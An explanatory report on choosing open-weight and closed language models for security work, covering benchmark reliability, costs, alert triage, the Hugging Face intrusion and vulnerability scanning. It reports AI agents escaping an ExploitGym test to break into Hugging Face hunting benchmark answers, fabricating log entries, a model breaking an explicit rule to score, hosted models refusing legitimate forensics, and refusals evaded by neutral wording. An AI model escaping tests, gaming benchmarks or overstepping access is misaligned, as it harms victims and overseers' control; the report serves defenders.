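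A lag in months is also a poor guide to how much weaker a model is. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, yet it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, the model GLM-5.2 matched, and Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The same lag can therefore mean a much larger difference in capability just after a jump than when closed models are improving slowly.

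Public benchmarks are harder to trust because models may remember the code used in them. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the planted change by comparison. Pogorelec reports that closed models do this too, and that cutting off internet access does not prevent it. A model cannot rely on this kind of recall to find flaws in a company's private code.

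CAISI's scores suggest that this may matter more for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. The two tests contain different kinds of tasks, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general ability, found a similar pattern across many benchmarks, with public tests underestimating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

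### Prices

The open-weight models in AISI's study were much cheaper than the closed ones they matched. At the prices developers advertised in July, a full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

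These figures are for models rented by the token, so a team using its own hardware could pay more or less per task. The short-task figures also cover only problems that were easy for both models, so they are a poor guide to the cost of hard ones. Some newer open-weight models cost more than V4-Pro. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Kimi K3 cost $0.84 on a general index of economically useful work, where both had the same overall score.

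For the price of one Opus run on the network, a team could run V4-Pro about 70 times. This helps when software can check the results, for example by testing whether an input crashes a program. If an analyst has to read every answer, the time spent reviewing makes 70 attempts far more expensive than one good one.

### What defenders cannot learn from these scores

The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The Last Ones has no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert, and its designers built in a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI therefore describe Kimi K3's one success as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems.

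The larger problem for defenders is that the tests leave out most of their job. Of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index in June, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM was explicitly about defence. In it, the model reads reports on attackers' methods and writes rules to detect them in logs, and is scored on how well the rules work. That is useful, but the benchmark does not test whether the model can triage alerts or reconstruct what an intruder did.

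Attack tests also give too little weight to false alarms. An attacker can try ten things and use the one that works, while a defender has to deal with the other nine. In the CyberGym study, AI agents looking for new flaws produced 759 crashes. People sorted through them and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Such advantages could save a security team weeks of work without changing the model's CyberGym score.

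Software tests such as CAISI's provide the closest evidence on patches, but it is indirect. A patch can pass a project's tests and still leave the flaw open, or break something the tests do not cover. Whether a model reports honestly on its own work gets even less attention. A model that writes "no further machines affected" after checking half the logs has failed badly at incident response, but a score for attack ability would not reflect that. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule to reach correct answers, which is a reason to check what it reports about its own work.

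Attack scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. A model that can't follow a known attack through a simulated network will probably struggle to recognise one in logs, and reverse engineering takes much the same skill in attack and defence. To choose from the shortlist, a team needs evidence of how the models perform on its own work.

### A team's own test

Most security teams already have the material for a better test in their records of past incidents and repaired bugs. A reasonable procedure is as follows:

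1. Choose one job, such as sorting a night's alerts. Write down how well the team does it now and how good a model would have to be to help.
2. Collect past cases with known outcomes: real incidents, alerts that proved harmless, and code from before and after the team fixed a bug. Prefer private and recent cases, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training.
3. Remove the answers. They turn up in ticket titles, programmers' notes, file names and later log entries. Keep the answer key somewhere the agent cannot reach.
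4. Install the exact version of the model that the team would use, and check the installation by reproducing a score the developer has published.
5. Give every model the same harness, tools, time and token budget. Include an ordinary hosted model, using only cases that the team is allowed to send outside.
6. Run every case at least five times and keep all the results, including refusals.
7. Record recall (the share of real problems the model found), precision (the share of its reported findings that were real), computing cost and the minutes staff spent checking.
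8. Read a sample of the transcripts, including some from successful runs, to see how the model reached its answers.

The installation check matters because a wrong setting can make a good model score poorly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed form, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. It used the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and then confirmed that it could reproduce Z.ai's results on two general benchmarks. A team that compresses a model further to fit a smaller machine should test that version, because the published scores do not apply to it.

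The wording of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly malicious, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks, which stated no malicious purpose. In AISI's study, V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which malware analysts need most. A refusal that disappears on a second attempt is a minor nuisance for an analyst at a keyboard, but it can leave a task unfinished in an automated overnight run.

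Teams should run each test several times because an agent's results can vary from run to run. If a model has a 30% chance of spotting an intrusion on each run, its chance of spotting it at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Reporting only whether the model found the intrusion within five attempts would make it look good, but a team that runs it once a night would miss the intrusion on most nights. Teams should score the model the way they intend to use it. If they plan to run it five times and combine the answers, they should count the false alarms from all five runs.

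Tests can overstate a model's precision, because a test set usually contains a much higher proportion of real incidents than ordinary traffic does. For example, a team might test a model on 200 past alerts, 20 of them real. If the model flags 30 alerts and 18 of those are real, its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. It has also wrongly flagged 12 of the 180 harmless alerts, or about 7%. At the same rates, given 10,000 alerts of which 100 are real, it would catch about 90 real ones but also flag about 660 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 12%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what analysts do now. If they read all 10,000 alerts, reading 750 would be a large improvement, though 750 is still far more than the 60% figure would have led the team to expect. A team can avoid this surprise by including harmless alerts in the test set in roughly their normal proportion, or by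 doing this calculation before it buys anything.

A small test can't reliably separate models with similar results. A model that finds 18 of 20 incidents could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so it is not clearly better than one that finds 16. If two models are that close, the team should choose between them on cost, confidentiality and how easily staff can check the answers. The team should also set aside a few cases for testing the next model, which will probably arrive within months. It can use half of the remaining cases to improve its harness, but it should score the current model only on the other half.

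## Sorting alerts and investigating an intrusion

A language model can help at every step of an investigation, from reading logs to listing what the intruder reached, changed and took. Providers of hosted models generally allow alert triage, so refusals are mainly a problem in the later steps, where the model has to read the intruder's commands and code.

| Step | What the model does | What a person confirms |
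|---|---|---|
| Collect telemetry | Writes searches and puts logs from different systems into one format | Every relevant machine was logging for the whole period, and the clocks agree |
| Sort alerts | Looks up the activity around each alert, then closes or escalates it | Every escalated alert, and a regular sample of the closed ones |
| Rebuild the timeline | Decodes disguised commands, groups related events and puts them in order | The original log entries behind each important event |
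| Extract indicators of compromise (traces such as file names and internet addresses) | Lists traces to search for on other machines | The trace is not also part of normal business, before anyone blocks it |
| List exposed credentials | Finds the passwords and keys that the intruder could read | The list is complete, and the old credentials no longer work |
| Separate real damage from decoys | Compares what the intruder attempted with what happened | Any conclusion that a system or a set of data is safe |

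### Collecting logs and sorting alerts

Telemetry is the record that computers, programs and network equipment keep of their own activity. A model can analyse only the telemetry it receives. If a server stops logging, the model will probably not detect this unless it has a list of the servers that should be sending logs.

The amount of telemetry is also a problem. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, a benchmark built from recordings of attacks and normal activity. One five-minute recording contains 1.2 million log lines. Ordinary software cut it to about 5,200 by keeping only which program acted on which file, process or connection. Some models did better on every task with the compact version, but others did not, so a team should test both versions on the model it plans to use.

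To triage an alert, an agent searches the logs for related activity, then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. Escalating a harmless alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but closing a real one can be far worse because nobody may ever look at it again.

Such agents miss many attack alerts when built in common ways. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. They gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to agents with five different designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best design missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

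About a third of these misses came after searches that found nothing. In four of the designs, when none of the agent's searches returned a record, it closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong machine or hour. Having the agent review its own answer made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

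Tsegai and colleagues then built a stricter system with separate roles. An investigator agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger, which cannot see the investigator's reasoning, looks for flaws in the verdict, and a judge makes the decision. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Using the same model, GPT-4.1, this system missed 3% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

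The researchers also tried the system with five open-weight models, on 300 of the alerts:

| Model | Attack alerts caught | Escalated alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (hosted) | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma4 31B | 100% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 10% |

The number before the "B" in each open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on a single graphics card, and it matched GPT-4.1 while models many times its size did not. A team choosing a triage model should therefore test some small ones too.

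However, the main test was easier than sorting a real queue of alerts. Two web-server detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than any of the AI systems did. Results were more encouraging on a second recording with more varied attacks, where the stricter system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of the 317 harmless ones.

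Other benchmarks are limited as tests of this job. CyberSOCEval is named after the security operations centre, where triage happens, but Tsegai and colleagues describe it as a test of malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) does test triage, and OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised nearly all of its false alarms. But real attacks made up 50 of the 100 alerts in one of its test sets and 5 of the 35 in the other, a far higher share than in practice.

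### Why most flagged alerts will be false

Suppose a company receives 100,000 alerts and 20 of them are real. Its model catches 95% of the real alerts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Real alerts flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Harmless alerts flagged: 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

In this example, analysts would have to read about 53 false alarms for every real alert. The example's error rates are close to those of the stricter system, which caught 97% of the attack alerts in its main test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But 95% of the alerts that system escalated in the test were real, because attacks made up 18% of the alerts, compared with 0.02% in the example.

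Catching all 20 real alerts would barely change the analysts' workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of alerts to read from 1,019 to about 119, which at ten minutes each would take about 20 hours instead of 170.

An independent check can reduce false alarms. In the main test, the judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, all of them false alarms, which cut the total from 43 to 12 without dismissing a real attack. Grouping similar alerts also helps, because one detection rule can fire hundreds of times on the same harmless pattern. Successful logins to a mail server accounted for 433 of the harmless alerts in that test, and an analyst could close many such alerts with one decision.

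If the model misses a real alert, it may not matter as long as the same intrusion sets off several others, since the team only has to catch one. But the team can't treat each alert as an independent chance, because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar alerts. All five of the common designs missed the same 26 attack alerts.

Cost may be the best reason to use an open-weight model for triage. The stricter system cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, or roughly $11,000 for 100,000 alerts. A model the size of Qwen3.5 9B needs little hardware, and round-the-clock triage would keep that hardware in use.

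### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder's recorded activity at Hugging Face ran from early on Thursday 9 July 2026 until the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Saturday accounted for 44% of it, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the detailed report that Hugging Face released on 27 July.

Hugging Face's model-assisted triage caught the break-in, but late, when several signals fitted together. According to the detailed report, several tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but nobody had raised the priority of those signs or connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes, including at weekends.

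The team then had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The requests contained real attack commands and code, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

Hugging Face switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model decoded most of the intruder's disguised commands, and the team used AI to rebuild the timeline and list the exposed credentials. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. No attacker data or credentials left its systems during this part of the analysis, although the earlier requests had presumably sent some to a provider.

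The losses turned out to be small. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested that they contained tasks and answers from the ExploitGym and CyberGym benchmarks. It had also read some records of searches on the dataset service.

The intruders turned out to be the two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, the ExploitGym benchmark, and were looking for its answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report says the company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had published its first account, without knowing who was responsible.

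OpenAI had also misjudged an alert. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Less than two weeks later, agents broke out of the same kind of test and reached Hugging Face. Whether the analyst is a person or a model, knowing where an alert came from does not always make it safe to close.

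### From the timeline to the damage

Hugging Face's team sorted about 17,600 recovered actions into roughly 6,280 groups. While shutting the intruder out, the team retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside system that the agent had used as a base, and could then match them against the company's own records. Most victims have only the incomplete traces left on their own machines.

A model may fill such a gap with an event that sounds likely but never happened. An intruder may also have planted text in the logs to mislead the model. Every entry in the timeline should link to the log lines behind it, and anything the model inferred should be labelled as inference. Checking all 17,600 actions by hand would use up the time the model saves, but a person can check the few dozen that show when the intruder got in, how far it went and whether it is still there.

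The indicators of compromise need a similar check before anyone acts on them. At Hugging Face, the intruder sent its traffic through public services that employees and customers also use, so blocking every address on a model's list could have disrupted the company's own work. Patterns of behaviour may be more useful for recognising an AI intruder. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists parallel activity, repeated actions and log entries that the attacking model had made up.

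Decoding mattered most for finding exposed credentials. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of them because the rest were in disguised traffic. If the team had replaced only the ones it found that way, the other three-quarters would still have worked. A team can rely less on a complete list by replacing every credential the intruder might have reached. Hugging Face began a wider precautionary replacement, and the Cloud Security Alliance counts mass replacement among the measures that worked. The model's list still helps a team decide which credentials to replace first.

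Logs can also make an intrusion look more destructive than it was. Most of the agent's actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's detailed report, told Forlini that the agent sent every destructive command to the company's cloud service as a simulation only. A model that reads the commands without the responses could report deletions that never happened.

The reverse mistake, missing real damage, is more dangerous. The agent had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, so the company needed proof that the agent had not changed it. Staff looked for unauthorised changes and compared the published software with its expected digital fingerprints. Network records also showed that nobody had copied an internal database in bulk. A model can suggest such checks and help carry them out, but its statement that the code looks clean is not evidence.

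A damage report also has to be clear about which kind of data it covers. OpenAI's investigation found that the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. This is consistent with the statement that they opened only five customer datasets, because the code belonged to Hugging Face. But someone who read only that statement could easily conclude that the agents had taken nothing else.

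### What the case proves

Hugging Face showed that refusals can obstruct a real investigation, and that a company can keep using a model without sending its evidence outside. Both findings matter to incident responders, but they come from one company, and the refusals came from one provider's models.

The case does not show that an open-weight model was the only solution. Hugging Face published no comparison with a vetted-access model, which might have accepted more of the work. No second group of analysts investigated the same logs without AI, so "hours instead of days" is the company's estimate of the time saved. Hugging Face also employs people who run large models. A company that had to rent servers and learn to install GLM-5.2 during the emergency would have saved less time, or none.

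Outside confirmation is limited. In July, noze noted that the detailed account came from the victim, Hugging Face, and that no independent forensic team had confirmed it. OpenAI's later report, based on its own records, supports the main course of events, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. But OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

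Measures other than better AI could also have helped. According to noze, the intrusion became serious largely because of ordinary mistakes in setting up accounts and keys. A configuration error gave one shared account administrator rights across several internal systems. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, says its existing detection rules already watch for the types of behaviour involved. That is easier to say after an attack than before one, and Hugging Face also had signals but failed to put them together soon enough.

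The case supports Hugging Face's narrow advice to have an in-house model ready before an incident without dropping safety measures on hosted models. It gives much weaker support to Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue's claim that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

GLM-5.2's documented role was to explain the intrusion, and the attack ended when the security team cut off network access. Other defenders can use some of what Hugging Face learned. For example, Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers can switch on, but someone at each company has to do that and respond to the alerts. This supports Papadatos's reply that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang.

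### How models score on investigations

Graphistry, which makes software for investigating security data, tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June. The model solved 28 of 59 tasks, more than any other open-weight model tested and as many as some closed models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness, Louie.ai. Chance could account for part of that difference because there were only 59 tasks, and the harness probably accounts for some of it too.

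Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in security work. The model still failed more than half of the tasks. Hugging Face had experienced staff, the attacker's own logs and disguised text to decode, and it got good results from the same model. Decoding suits a model well because a person can usually tell whether the result makes sense.

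A newer test suggests that the gap between open and closed models may be small in this kind of work. SecIT Bench, made by Cribl, which sells software for managing logs, tests how well models carry out investigations. In the initial results, Grok-4.6 led with 80.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. The top four models, one of them open-source, were so close that Cribl considered them tied. They might be equally good, or the test might be too small to separate them. Either way, the result gives a security team little reason to pay much more for the top-scoring model.

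AuditBench shows why an overall score can mislead. It has separate tasks for alert triage and for finding three things an intruder may have done: set up a way to return, moved to another machine, or stolen data. Anand and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. In recordings the team made itself, Llama recognised all five attacks in the triage task without a false alarm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognised all five but flagged 18 of 21 harmless log extracts. Llama did worse at finding stolen data, detecting only one of five thefts, while GPT-5 and both Gemini models found all five.

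On harder recordings from a US defence research project, Llama flagged 24 of 145 harmless extracts in the triage task, compared with 12 for GPT-5 and 116 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model did well at tracing an intruder's movement between machines. The best found seven of 19 cases, and Llama found one. This weakness is serious because a team that loses track of an intruder may clean one machine and leave another compromised.

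Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores don't show which model a team should install today. Newer models may still make the same types of error, though. The tested models tended to treat unusual file names and bursts of activity as signs of an attack, but software updates and backups often produce both. When a model did recognise a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate. A team might therefore trust a model to describe an intrusion the team has already confirmed before trusting it to decide whether one has happened.

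An agent could also act on what it finds, for example by disconnecting a machine. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested this in simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. At each step the model could isolate a machine, set up a decoy or do nothing. With no extra training, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B held the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1% of steps in all three networks. Smaller models were less reliable.

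However, the simulated attacker followed a fixed sequence, whereas a real one would adapt. In the simulation, isolating a healthy machine only lowered the model's score, but on a hospital ward it could shut down equipment that patients need. A team could reasonably let a model disconnect an office laptop without asking, but it should require a person's approval before the model disconnects any server that patients or customers depend on.

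## Finding vulnerabilities in your own software

A security team can also search its organisation's own software for flaws before an intruder uses them. It has an advantage over outsiders because it holds all the source code and can fix what it finds. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research led by the US standards institute NIST, counted entries in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities. In the first ten months of 2026, vendors and software projects registered 2.8 times as many flaws in their own products as a year earlier. Entries from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. But vendors could always read their own code, so better tools are a likely explanation.

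### How a scan works

Programs that accept requests from the internet, check passwords or decide who may see which record are usually the best place to start a scan, because an intruder can reach them and a flaw there does the most damage. Test files and automatically generated code can be scanned later.

A large program rarely fits into a single request, so the harness has to divide it. DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, first lists candidate files by searching the code for simple text patterns that often accompany flaws. An agent then investigates these files in batches and reports suspected flaws, each with a severity rating and an explanation. In a separate session, the same model rechecks each report and labels it real, false, already fixed or uncertain.

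According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, the company's security researchers use a framework that runs the same task on every component and changes only the details in the prompt. They keep the tasks small, even for models that can read a lot at once, because small tasks are easier to control and debug.

The remaining reports then go to people, or to software that tries to trigger each flaw. The model's second look removes many false reports, but it also removes some real ones. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) used DeepSec to test 24 combinations of model and harness. After duplicates were removed, the models had kept 3,979 genuine findings and rejected another 455 genuine ones. A team that scans critical code should probably save the rejected reports and read a sample of them.

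### Private code and repeated scans

Security teams can use an open-weight model to scan their software while keeping the source code confidential. Avoiding refusals is seldom a reason to use one, because providers of hosted models generally permit code review. The security consultancy SRLabs ran a small Qwen model on a Mac laptop to search a financial app and a voting app. Its report, *Beyond Fable*, says that the model finished each app in under 90 minutes without human help, and that no source code left the machine. The model produced about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the cloud, including some that neither of them found. SRLabs warns that a similar number of findings doesn't mean similar ability. SRLabs got the best results by pairing a local model with a stronger cloud model that never received the source code.

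The other reason is that repeated scans find more flaws. In the tests by Galea Curmi and Wilde, an average scan found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two scans. Programmers also change code every day, and each change can add a flaw. Once a company owns the hardware, an extra scan costs it very little. Its copy of the model also stays the same, so when a scan finds a new flaw, the team knows that the cause is a change in the code or chance, not an update by a provider.

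An open-weight model may not be cheaper than a closed one for a team that pays by the token. Based on the study's figures, one scan of 150 files cost about $105 with GLM-5.3 and $36 with the much smaller Qwen 3.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, cost about $12 and found more flaws than Qwen. A year of nightly scans would cost roughly $38,000 with GLM, $13,000 with Qwen and $4,200 with Luna. Most teams would rescan only changed files and spend far less, but Luna would still be the cheapest of the three.

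### Open and closed models on the same code

In June, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested models on a common access-control flaw called an insecure direct object reference. For example, a web application might show customer 41's record at an address ending in 41 without checking who is asking. Anyone with an account could then change the number and read someone else's record. The flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous command that a scanner could look for, so the model has to work out which users should be able to see which records.

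The test used real open-source applications in which Semgrep already knew where the flaws were. Every model received the same prompt, which described this type of flaw and suggested how to search for it. The open-weight models ran in a simple harness, while Anthropic's models ran in the company's own harness, Claude Code. Semgrep ranked the results by F1, which combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

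F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, if code has 40 real flaws and a tool makes ten reports, eight of them correct, its precision is 80%, its recall is 20% and its F1 is 32%.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 32%, and that GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each real flaw it found. The 32% seems to be an average, because the detailed results list Claude Code at 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 was therefore only two points ahead of the best Claude result, in a single run. The other open-weight models scored between 17% and 23%, so even in June GLM-5.2's score was weak evidence of how open-weight models perform in general.

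The picture changed in August, when Semgrep ran newer models on the same type of flaw. These are some of the results in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026):

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 58.8% | 65.6% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% | 36.9% | $0.33 |
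| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 81.6% | 13.9% | 23.8% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% | $1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 88.9% | 6.7% | 12.5% | $0.02 |

Opus 5 found more than twice as many of the real flaws as the best open-weight model, Kimi K3. The open-weight models were usually right when they reported a flaw, but they missed most of the real ones. GLM-5.2's F1 had dropped by 12 points since June, and GLM-5.3 did slightly worse than GLM-5.2. Semgrep warned that results on this task vary from run to run, and had not yet confirmed whether GLM-5.3 was really worse. GLM-5.2 led Claude Code by seven points in June, but its score later fell by more than that, so the lead is weak evidence that it was the better model.

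Galea Curmi and Wilde, of the investment firm Georgian, got a very different ranking. They scanned a gateway that passes requests to AI services, a working product whose flaws were not public at the time. The models may have seen the code in training, but they couldn't have memorised reports of its flaws. Each combination of model and harness ran twice. A model from a different family then reviewed the reports, and the researchers tried to confirm the reported flaws with working demonstrations.

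| Model | Confirmed security flaws per scan | False or unresolved reports | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (open-weight) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 83 | 13.9% | $1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version (open-weight) | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
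| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

GLM-5.3, near the bottom in Semgrep's August test, came first here, and Opus 5 found fewer flaws than three of the open-weight models. The scoring may explain part of the reversal. Semgrep compares a model's reports with a list of known flaws of one type, whereas Galea Curmi and Wilde count any security flaw that survives their review, which favours a model that reports many different problems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their developers' own harnesses, while the open-weight models in the table ran in a very basic one and might have done better with a better one.

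The flaw counts should also be read with caution. The 24 combinations found 265 distinct security flaws in about 150 files, which is surprisingly high for a working product. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that a program's owners may accept some of these as tolerable risks, or may already block them with protections outside the scanned code. Owners also often consider the models' severity ratings too high.

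Running several models seems to help, at least on this code. Even in two scans, GLM-5.3 found only 60% of the 265 flaws, and 38 of the flaws were each found by only one model. But the total of 265 leaves out any flaw that every model missed. In July, Semgrep could count missed flaws because it had a list of 27 known access-control flaws in one difficult program. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) reports that five models, with five scans each, found eight of the 27 between them, while the best single model, Kimi K2.7, found seven. Adding models may therefore do very little to find the hard flaws.

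A third comparison tested attacks on running systems. Lebovic's company had found vulnerabilities in real organisations, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The company turned ten of these cases into penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to check its security. Each model had to find and exploit the flaw, with a limit of 5 million or 25 million tokens. Because the flaws were never public, a model could not have learned the answers in training.

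*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compares models on ten scenarios from one company's past work. It reports that the open-weight GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which is about two months older, but worse than two newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop in compressed form also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The sample is small, but this is one of the few tests on flaws found in real organisations.

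Across these comparisons, the best open-weight models can find many real flaws, and sometimes find more than well-known closed models. Closed models had their clearest lead in Semgrep's August results, where Opus 5 missed far fewer of the known flaws. They were also more consistent in the July audit. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reported almost the same flaws in every scan, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 reported some flaws in only one or two of the five scans.

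### What the harness adds

The harness made a larger difference than the choice of model in Semgrep's June test. GPT-5.5 scored 20% with little more than a prompt, and 61% in the harness that Semgrep built for its own product. Claude scored 28% in Claude Code (Opus 4.7 and 4.8) and 53% in Semgrep's harness (Opus 4.8). Semgrep's harness lists all the endpoints (the addresses where an application accepts requests), then selects the relevant code and directs the model to it. A missing check is much easier for the model to notice when it has a complete list of the places that should have one. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this result. It ran none of the open-weight models in its harness, so the test doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would have gained.

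Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the effect on weaker and stronger models separately. Their minimal prompt did little more than ask for a code review. The detailed prompt told the model to think like an attacker and gave it a table of about 27 types of flaw. It also explained how to rate severity, how to recognise false alarms and how attackers commonly get round login checks. In a further version, they added a map of the code showing which functions call which, where outside data enters and which risky operations are nearby. They made the map with CodeQL, a program that analyses code without a language model.

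| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |

The numbers are confirmed security flaws per scan. Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the gain from the minimal prompt to the version with the map, which falls from 96% for Gemma to nothing for GPT-5.5. That supports their view that weaker models benefit most from help. But the detailed prompt accounts for most of the improvement. When the researchers added the map, Gemma found more flaws and the other three models found fewer.

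GLM-5.1's result with the detailed prompt is the most striking in the table, but the share of false or unresolved reports also rose from 13% to 28%, and the cost of a scan rose from $13 to $71. Some of the extra flaws may therefore come from a longer search rather than better instructions. There were only two scans per version, and results could differ by a third between them, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

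Models also don't always use the tools a harness provides. In another version, the researchers let each model query the map whenever it wanted. GPT-5.5 queried it in every batch of files, but Gemma did so in only three of 32 batches in each scan. Putting the information directly into the prompt may work better for a small model. A team setting up an open-weight model should write good instructions first, then add one tool at a time and keep only those that improve the results on its own code.

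### Models trained for the job

A team can also fine-tune a model to use a particular method of searching for vulnerabilities. Axios reports that Z.ai did something similar before releasing GLM-5.3, training it on security tasks in controlled environments. It is hard to get enough training tasks with answers that a computer can check. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open method for making such tasks from public vulnerability records.

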